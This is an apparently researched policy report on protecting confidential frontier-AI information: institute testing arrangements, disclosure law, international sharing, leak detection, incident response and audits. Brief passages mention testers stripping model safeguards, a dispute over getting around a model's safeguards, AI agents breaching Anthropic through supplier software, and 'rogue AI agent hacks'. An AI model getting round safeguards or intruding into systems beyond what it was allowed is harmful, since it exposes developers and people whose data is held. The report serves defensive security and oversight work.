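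Pistillo and Stix inferred that AISI uses the OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and COMMERCIAL marking. The institute mentions only the government's existing procedures for "commercially sensitive information" and some extra measures of its own. This is consistent with their inference but does not confirm it, and the practice may have changed since.

Government security experts worked with the institute on its systems. Specialists regularly try to break into the environment where the institute develops its tests, and security professionals help it prevent and manage incidents. The institute also warns that its own work may produce a more dangerous system than the one it received. For example, a model that testers have retrained to stop refusing harmful requests may need stronger protection than the original.

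AISI divides its staff into groups with different access. Each group has a list of named members, who see only what their role requires. The institute gives each main AI company and each round of pre-release testing its own code name. Code names help if someone overhears a remark or receives an email by mistake, but an outsider who knows which companies are about to release a model could probably guess what the names refer to. The institute does not state how large the groups are or what clearance their members need.

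### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

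NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. A developer that signs with CAISI may therefore be sharing information with many people outside CAISI. The announcement does not explain how CAISI marks or stores the information it receives, or when it deletes it.

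Some of this information could qualify as CUI because US law requires agencies to protect companies' trade secrets. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime.

Staff can also have conflicts of interest. An institute needs people who understand advanced models, and many of them have worked for a developer it tests. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so the worry may have been partly political. An institute can protect confidentiality more simply by keeping a developer's recent employees off the access lists for information from that developer's competitors.

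#### Classified testing

In a classified test, the government can use questions it would not show the developer. According to Pistillo and Stix, an October 2024 presidential memorandum assigned unclassified testing to the American institute and classified testing to other agencies. CAISI's 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order lets officials share these assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model has crossed the threshold without learning where the threshold is.

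The order also calls for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to these models. That access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and non-disclosure, with the details left to the framework. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that during the 30-day review the framework would limit which employees can use a model, keep the model in a high-security environment and require detailed access logs. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

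These controls are sensible, but outsiders cannot check them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the framework's details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was unpublished, and it still was in mid-October.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. This shortens the time the government holds an unreleased model, but it also gives the government much less warning than Pistillo and Stix want.

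The government receives commercial plans as well as models. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it said it had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and had told the government which partners would get early access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the statement.

### Freedom of information requests

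British and American law both let people request records from public bodies, but exempt some confidential material. Which exemptions apply depends partly on whether the developer supplied the information or the institute produced it.

| Record | UK Freedom of Information Act | US Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the developer supplied in confidence | Section 41, if the developer could sue over their release; section 43, if release would harm commercial interests | Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information |
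| The institute's own test results | Section 43, or section 24 if national security requires it | Exemption 4 if release would reveal what the developer supplied |
| Findings about a national security risk | Section 24 | Exemption 1, if officials have properly classified them |

Pistillo and Stix rely on the national security exemptions. These fit a finding that a model can help build a weapon, but not a developer's release date or an ordinary benchmark score, which must qualify under the commercial exemptions to be withheld.

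In Britain, officials can withhold information under sections 24 and 43 only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Section 41 has no separate public interest test, but judges consider the public interest when deciding whether a disclosure would break a duty of confidence.

In the US, a CUI marking does not by itself exempt a record from release. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers should therefore get that assurance in writing before sharing anything.

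An institute's own unclassified results are the hardest to protect. For example, an unpublished finding that a model is unexpectedly bad at medical questions would embarrass its developer but pose no security risk, and the public might have a strong interest in knowing it. An institute can promise to use every exemption that applies, but some requests for disclosure may still succeed.

### The EU AI Office

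The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to require developers to hand over documents (Article 91) and to evaluate their models, with the help of independent experts if it wants (Article 92). The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts these published powers with the American system, in which a classified threshold determines which models the government sees first.

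Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the act to keep information such as trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may ask only for data that they strictly need. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Neither AISI's description of its security nor NIST's announcement mentions a duty to delete data.

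This duty limits who else can see a developer's information, but does not stop the AI Office from using that information to act against the developer. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

#### A barrier between testers and enforcers

Pistillo and Stix suggest a "firewall" around the part of the AI Office that acts as a testing institute. In practice, testers would need their own managers, files and access lists, and those lists would exclude enforcement staff.

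Pistillo and Stix's two examples are the regulation that created the European Securities and Markets Authority and a directive on financial markets. Both require staff to keep companies' information secret and to disclose it only in a form that does not identify the company. As Pistillo and Stix describe them, these rules restrict what leaves the authority, not what one team may tell another inside it, so they do not quite show a barrier between teams.

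A complete barrier would also be dangerous. If testers found that a model already on sale could help someone make a weapon, the public would want them to tell the people who can restrict it. The rules should therefore include a short, specific list of findings that testers must pass on, which would leave most of the barrier in place. Developers should see the list beforehand.

#### Limited protection from liability

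Pistillo and Stix's other suggestion is to protect developers from some of the legal consequences of what they disclose. They offer several precedents:

- EU money-laundering law protects businesses and their staff from liability when they report information in good faith.
- The EU's cartel rules give full immunity from fines to the first company that provides enough evidence for an investigation.
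- The US Environmental Protection Agency waives part of the penalty for companies that voluntarily disclose their own violations.

The environmental policy is the closest match, because it deals with a company that finds a problem in its own operations. Cartel immunity works partly because each member fears that another will confess first, whereas a developer may be the only one that knows about a dangerous test result. The money-laundering rule mainly covers reports about customers.

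Protection should cover the disclosure but not what the developer does next. Otherwise a company could report a dangerous capability, release the model anyway and claim immunity.

#### Why the same problem arises in Washington

CAISI cannot fine anyone, but developers have to consider what the rest of the government can do. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to make sure it complied. RUSI attributes the order partly to a disagreement over a possible way around the models' safeguards.

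RUSI does not suggest that CAISI's tests led to the order, but a developer that finds a similar weakness might now hesitate to tell CAISI. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that the order made the new framework voluntary in name only. If developers feel forced to take part, they may hand over what officials request and volunteer little else. A barrier between CAISI's testers and the department's export-control staff could therefore be as useful as one inside the AI Office.

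### Sharing with other agencies and governments

An institute that passes a result to another body loses direct control of that result. Governments have long dealt with this problem when sharing classified information, and Pistillo and Stix recommend that AI institutes build on existing agreements, such as those the EU has with the UK and the US.

These treaties list which grades correspond to each other, so that the recipient knows how to protect what it receives. The earlier table of grades shows the rough equivalents. The EU–UK agreement requires the recipient to give the information the same protection as its own information at the corresponding grade, store it in secure facilities and show it only to people with a security clearance. The recipient must also get written approval from the government that supplied the information before passing it on.

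Originator consent, the rule that a recipient needs the supplier's permission to share information further, protects governments more than companies. If a developer gives a result to AISI and AISI sends it to the US government, the British government counts as the supplier and can approve further sharing without asking the developer. A developer that wants a veto has to put one in its original agreement with the institute.

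If AISI marks developers' results OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the US would probably handle them as CUI, outside the treaties' rules for classified exchange, because it has no equivalent classified grade. The two institutes would have to rely on their 2024 memorandum of understanding or write a separate agreement. Pistillo and Stix describe a possible model in policing, where an agreement requires the US to treat information with certain Europol markings as its own sensitive law-enforcement material. AI institutes could similarly agree on a common marking for unclassified test results and list the protections it requires.

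Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU under suitable confidentiality arrangements. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether this provision covers them.

#### Sending part of a report

Two American practices would let an institute share a warning without sharing all the information behind it. A "REL TO" marking lists the countries or organisations that may receive a document, and Pistillo and Stix imagine a "REL TO AISI" marking for cleared staff at institutes. A tearline separates the part of an intelligence report that partners may see from the details of sources and methods.

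A tearline for an AI test might state that an unreleased model can find a certain type of software flaw without help, and that hospitals should update a particular program within a month. The developer's name, the prompts and the transcripts would stay in the restricted part. Partners could still guess the developer, since few companies make models that capable, but they could not use the warning to repeat the result.

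#### What to share and what to withhold

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the two institutes to decide what to share with the wider international network of AI institutes. For any information that would be useful to share, an official asks whether it might contain a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institute should share the information. If the answer to either is yes, it should not, at least for now. Anything else needs an individual decision.

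| Share readily | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early safety research | Results of pre-release tests, before the model is released |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Results of pre-release tests, after the model is released | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets |
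| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of capabilities and risks | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr's main reason for caution is that developers could stop cooperating if an institute shared their information too widely. An institute without legal powers could not force them to cooperate, and might not know what to ask for.

Thurnherr's proposal conflicts with Pistillo and Stix's idea of an early warning system, in which institutes would alert each other to a model's worrying capabilities before its release. It would still allow some of these alerts, because an institute could share withheld material with a trusted ally, as AISI did when it shared its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results with its American counterpart. Institutes could reduce the remaining conflict by using tearlines to send the warning to the whole network and the evidence to only one or two allies.

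Thurnherr's two questions do not cover how much the recipient needs the information. An institute that relied on them would withhold both a routine score and evidence of an imminent danger to another country if they came from an unreleased model. It should have a separate emergency procedure for such dangers, with a named official who can approve a warning within hours.

It is unclear whether the US will share much under its new framework. Axios reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could become "trusted partners" with early access. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed a possible ban on sharing models with foreign governments among the unknowns. The June order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals everywhere, so read literally, it would have shut out AISI's testers too.

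### One target instead of five

An institute that tests every major developer's models may become a more attractive target than any single developer. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, which held them all in one place.

An institute that holds copies of several developers' secrets makes it more likely that all of them will leak in the same year. As a rough illustration, suppose five developers and one institute each have an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. Without the institute, the chance that all five developers lose their secrets that year is about one in three million. If the institute holds copies of everything, the chance is about 5%, because a breach of the institute alone would expose them all.

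An institute can avoid much of this risk by testing models without keeping copies of them, so that a thief who broke into the institute would find no weights. It can run its tests on the developer's servers or use a secure enclave, as Singapore's institute did in the Google pilot.

The thief could still find test results, transcripts, notes on how to get past safeguards, and logins to the developers' servers. Logins for models without safeguards would be especially valuable. An institute can limit the damage by encrypting each developer's results under a different key, making its logins expire after each test, and deleting dangerous transcripts once it has checked its conclusions.

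Testing a model without holding a copy is also harder when the test questions are classified, because officials cannot load them onto a company's ordinary servers. Either the model has to move to a classified government system or the developer needs its own approved facility. Axios describes the American framework as keeping models in high-security environments, but does not make clear whether the government or the developer would run those environments.

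### What outsiders cannot check

AISI describes its security in more detail than NIST's announcement does, but the description dates from before February 2025. Neither source includes penetration test results, the number of people who can see a developer's information or how long that information is kept. The American framework that might cover these points is secret.

CAISI's future is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that it had no permanent legal standing and that bills that would grant it had not passed. A developer should ask what would happen to its information if the centre closed or moved to another department.

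Even if neither institute has ever reported a leak, that would be weak evidence of good security, because an institute may not notice a theft or may have reasons not to disclose it. Institutes could publish some useful facts without helping an attacker, such as the security standard they follow, how long they keep developers' information, when an independent team last tested their systems, and how many of the serious weaknesses that team found remain unfixed.

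## Detecting a leak, responding to it and testing the controls

Information leaks are easy to miss because the owner still has the original. Google, for example, took about nineteen months to learn of Linwei Ding's first uploads.

### Signs of a leak

The most obvious sign of a leak is an unusual download. For model weights, a sudden rise in outgoing data justifies an immediate check, because few legitimate jobs send terabytes out of the network. Documents are harder to monitor, since a thief may need only one. It helps to compare each person's activity with their own past behaviour and with that of colleagues in the same job. An engineer who opens 300 files from a project he has never worked on should be asked why, but a safety reviewer may do the same every week as part of the job.

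Decoy credentials give a clearer signal. A decoy is a password or key that looks real but no honest person has a reason to use. The owner leaves it where a thief would look, such as in a configuration file, and gets an alert when someone tries it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an attack on a group of honeypots, which are machines set up to attract intruders. Over six days, the attack used six rented Google Cloud machines to steal 53 decoy keys to Amazon's cloud service. Each key was tried on the cheapest AI model available there within ten seconds of being stolen.

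A developer could put a different decoy key in each compartment, so that an alert also shows where the intruder has been. But an intruder who reads files without trying the keys will not set off an alert, and employees who know about the decoys will avoid them. The company's own AI agents may also set off alerts by trying decoy keys they find while exploring a code repository, so the security team needs to know which accounts belong to agents.

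Decoys can expose leaks at suppliers too. According to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials, and strangers later visited the addresses and used the credentials. The newsletter does not give the share of prompts that leaked, so it is evidence that such leaks happen but not of how common they are. An evaluator could use the same method to test a developer's promise not to store the evaluator's questions. If someone used a decoy, that would show that something had gone wrong, but a lack of use would not prove that the developer had kept its promise.

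A security team can also search the web for distinctive wording from protected documents, much as developers search training data for canary strings. Each search sends the wording to a search company, so the team should pick a distinctive sentence that reveals nothing sensitive.

A rival's sudden knowledge is the weakest sign of a leak, because competitors often make the same discovery independently, such as finding that a certain way of filtering data works. The evidence is stronger if the rival repeats an arbitrary choice or a mistake, such as a misspelled setting, because two companies are unlikely to do that by chance.

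### Tracing a document to one reader

The owner of a leaked document may be able to tell whose copy it was if each recipient's copy was worded slightly differently. For example, some copies might say "about 40%" and others "roughly 40%". Each place with two possible wordings doubles the number of distinct copies, so ten places give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The owner records which combination each recipient gets. Differences in wording survive retyping and also show up in a photograph of a screen, which file-tracking software cannot mark.

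A leaker can weaken or defeat this method:

- **Quoting a short passage.** If the passage contains only three of the ten places, it narrows 1,024 recipients to 128.
- **Paraphrasing.** A chatbot can reword the whole document in seconds, which removes every variation.
- **Comparing copies.** Two randomly chosen copies differ in five places on average. Two leakers who compare theirs can find those places and mix the wordings. The other five places still fit 32 of the 1,024 recipients, and the mixed version may exactly match an innocent person's copy.

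When there are few readers, extra variations help identify a leaker who alters the text. Six places would be enough to distinguish 40 people, but with ten the owner can choose 40 combinations that differ from one another in at least four places. If the leaker changes one wording, the leaked text differs from the leaker's copy in one place and from everyone else's in at least three.

Even a perfect match identifies only the leaked copy, not the person who leaked it. Someone else may have photographed the recipient's screen or stolen her login, so the match should prompt further investigation.

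### Why most alerts concern innocent people

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, three of whom are leaking, and its monitoring system flags 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakers | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Other staff | 30 | 2,967 | 2,997 |
| All staff | about 33 | about 2,967 | 3,000 |

The system raises about 33 alerts, and fewer than three of them identify a leaker. Most of the alerts flag innocent people because the company has far more of them than leakers, even though the system is rarely wrong about any one person.

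An alert is still useful because it raises the chance that the flagged employee is leaking from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. That is enough to justify a discreet look at the logs, but not to suspend someone or search their home. The company cannot tell from the number of alerts whether it has a leaker, since it would get about 30 even if everyone were honest.

A second test could remove most of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 2.4 leakers and 0.3 innocent employees would fail both. But the two tests together would miss 19% of leakers instead of 10%. Real tests are also seldom independent. An innocent engineer finishing a large project may download many files and work late at night, and so fail both.

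Monitoring fewer people may work better. If the company applied the first test only to the 40 people who can reach its weights, it would expect less than one false alarm. It could then investigate every alert properly.

### Responding to an accidental exposure

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, Fortune, March 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to the public. They included a draft announcement saying that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Two outside security researchers separately found and reviewed the material. Anthropic confirmed the exposure and blamed "human error" in configuring the content management system it used to publish its blog.

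The public account covers only part of Anthropic's response. A developer in the same position should take these steps, in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. The developer should save the access logs and a copy of the settings before changing anything, because many systems delete logs automatically. If an outside company runs the software, that company may hold the logs.
2. Revoke access. Anthropic stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents after Fortune alerted it. If saving the logs would take more than a few minutes, this step should come first. The security research group Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers put exposed credentials to use within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges.
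3. Judge what outsiders could have seen. Many of the files were unused images and logos. Others described the new model's abilities and a private retreat for European chief executives, and one had a title that mentioned an employee's parental leave. Unless complete logs show otherwise, the developer should assume that someone copied everything.
4. Tell partners and authorities. In this case the people to tell would include early customers of the model, guests at the retreat and the employee. Staff should use a channel that an intruder cannot read, so they should not plan the response on Slack if Slack messages have leaked. EU data protection law generally allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.
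5. Replace compromised credentials and test items. The developer should cancel every key or password in the exposed files and stop scoring any test question that appeared there. Red Canary, another security company, recommends keys that expire quickly and have narrow permissions. These limit the damage from thieves like those who tried the decoy keys within ten seconds, since no security team can react that fast.
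6. Record the cause, the people responsible for fixing it and the date by which they will do so.

"Human error" is not a sufficient entry for the last step. Nolan reports that the software made uploaded files public unless the user changed a setting. With thousands of files, somebody was almost certain to forget. A better remedy would be to make files private by default and have a program outside the company's network regularly try to open unpublished ones.

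#### The second exposure

Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) put the leak at about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic had uploaded the original code to NPM, a service for sharing software, when it meant to upload only the finished version. The files contained no model weights, and the company said they exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. But they showed how the software around the model directs its work, and they gave further evidence of the unreleased model in the earlier leak.

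Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It was still a compromise under the Cabinet Office's definition, which includes unintentional exposure. Roy Paz, one of the two researchers who had found the earlier files, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the checks themselves failed to stop the upload, and reminding staff to follow them would not prevent another one. A similar exposure of Claude Code in February 2025 suggests that the company had not fully fixed the cause.

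### Leaked information cannot be recalled

Anthropic tried to remove the code from GitHub with copyright notices. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes a PC Mag report that GitHub at first processed notices against a network of 8,100 repositories. Anthropic later cut the request to one repository and 96 copies of it. Meanwhile, a developer used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to help rewrite the core design in another programming language. According to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, the rewrite, Claw-Code, became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. Its creators say it contains no Anthropic files. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it, so even a fully successful takedown would have left those ideas in circulation.

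A developer cannot take back leaked weights or a training method that rivals have learned, so after such a theft it can only try to reduce the harm. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the developer should quickly tell governments and major software companies which kinds of flaw the model can find, so that they can start fixing them. If an insight leaks, the developer should check whether the compartment around it still protects anything. If rivals already have the whole method, the restrictions only slow down the company's own staff.

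### Testing the controls

#### Internal exercises

The cheapest test is a rehearsal in which managers work through a fictional leak. It can show that nobody knows who may shut down a server on a Sunday, or that the only list of emergency contacts is on the system the fictional intruder controls. It does not test whether the monitoring works.

The company can stage leaks to test how well it detects and responds to them. It might ask 20 volunteers to copy harmless dummy documents and send them outside the company in different ways, without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches 18, the detection rate is 90%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. The company should also record how long each alert took and how long the team then needed to cut off access.

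Exercises should cover internal tools as well as the systems that hold secrets. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of tools such as the isolated environments where researchers test models, according to NDTV. Employees often modified these tools, sometimes without anyone checking the changes. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

#### Penetration tests

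Outside penetration tests provide better evidence, because the testers can find routes the company never considered. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported a break-in under this programme. After its human researchers had failed for several days, Cathedral used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic says they did not reach source code or weights.

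Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the test activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. This is much faster than nineteen months, but "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, says Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

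Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A tester who reads real secrets causes a leak, so the contract should name the systems the tester may enter, require a complete record of its actions and provide dummy files for it to steal. However, restricting which systems a tester may enter can leave weaknesses undiscovered. If the contract had covered only Anthropic's own software, Cathedral would not have found the route through Anthropic's suppliers.

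A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the next attacker may have more time, better tools or an accomplice on the staff. Test results also go out of date as the company changes its systems and AI agents improve. A test by unaided humans in the same week would have produced a far more reassuring result for Anthropic.

#### Independent audits

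An auditor compares what an organisation does with a written standard or with its own promises. This is a good way to find controls that are documented but not followed. For example, the auditor can check the list of people with access to the weights against the permissions on the servers, and check whether a second person approved each copy.

Auditors usually examine a sample. An auditor who checks 60 approvals and finds no problems can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all approvals are faulty. In a company with 10,000 approvals a year, nearly 500 could still be faulty, and a thief needs only one. The auditor should therefore check every record of the few actions that could expose a whole model, such as making a full copy of the weights.

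### What the law requires

#### European Union

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, agree to set a security goal stating which attackers, including insiders, they intend to stop. The code also covers testing security through attempted break-ins, bug bounties and, where a company lacks the expertise, outside reviews. Signatories must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the theft of its weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning about it.

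The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' summer hacking incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The European Commission first used its new powers under the EU AI Act in late August, when it sent companies two sets of information requests. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, including how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety,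 transparency measures*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the security questions went to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

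The requests are legally binding, but The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls them "a preliminary step" before a possible formal investigation, so receiving one does not imply wrongdoing. Checking the answers will take expertise, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The answers are also sensitive because a full account of a developer's defences would help a thief. BagheeraAltered's newsletter reports that hackers attacked the Commission in late October but does not mention the AI Office's files.

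#### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with a framework that commits it to very little.

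Its reporting rule is narrower than the European one. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state stole a developer's most capable model, this provision would not require the developer to report the theft until it resulted in such harm. A signatory to the EU code would have five days to report it. Neither rule would likely cover an exposure like that of Anthropic's blog drafts.

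Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI developers, which lets outsiders check whether a company follows its own published rules. SB 53 does not require an independent audit.

#### What a required audit can establish

An audit under such a law can establish that a control existed on a certain date, that staff followed it in the cases the auditor examined, and that the company's public description of it was accurate. This is useful when the company's main duty is to keep a published promise. The audit cannot establish that nobody has stolen anything, and a favourable report, like a high score on SP 800-171, does not show that a capable attacker would fail.

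An audit's value depends heavily on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may examine. An auditor who relies on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. The audit also has to cover more than the machines that store the weights, because an audit of those machines alone could have passed a company whose publishing software was making its unreleased plans public.
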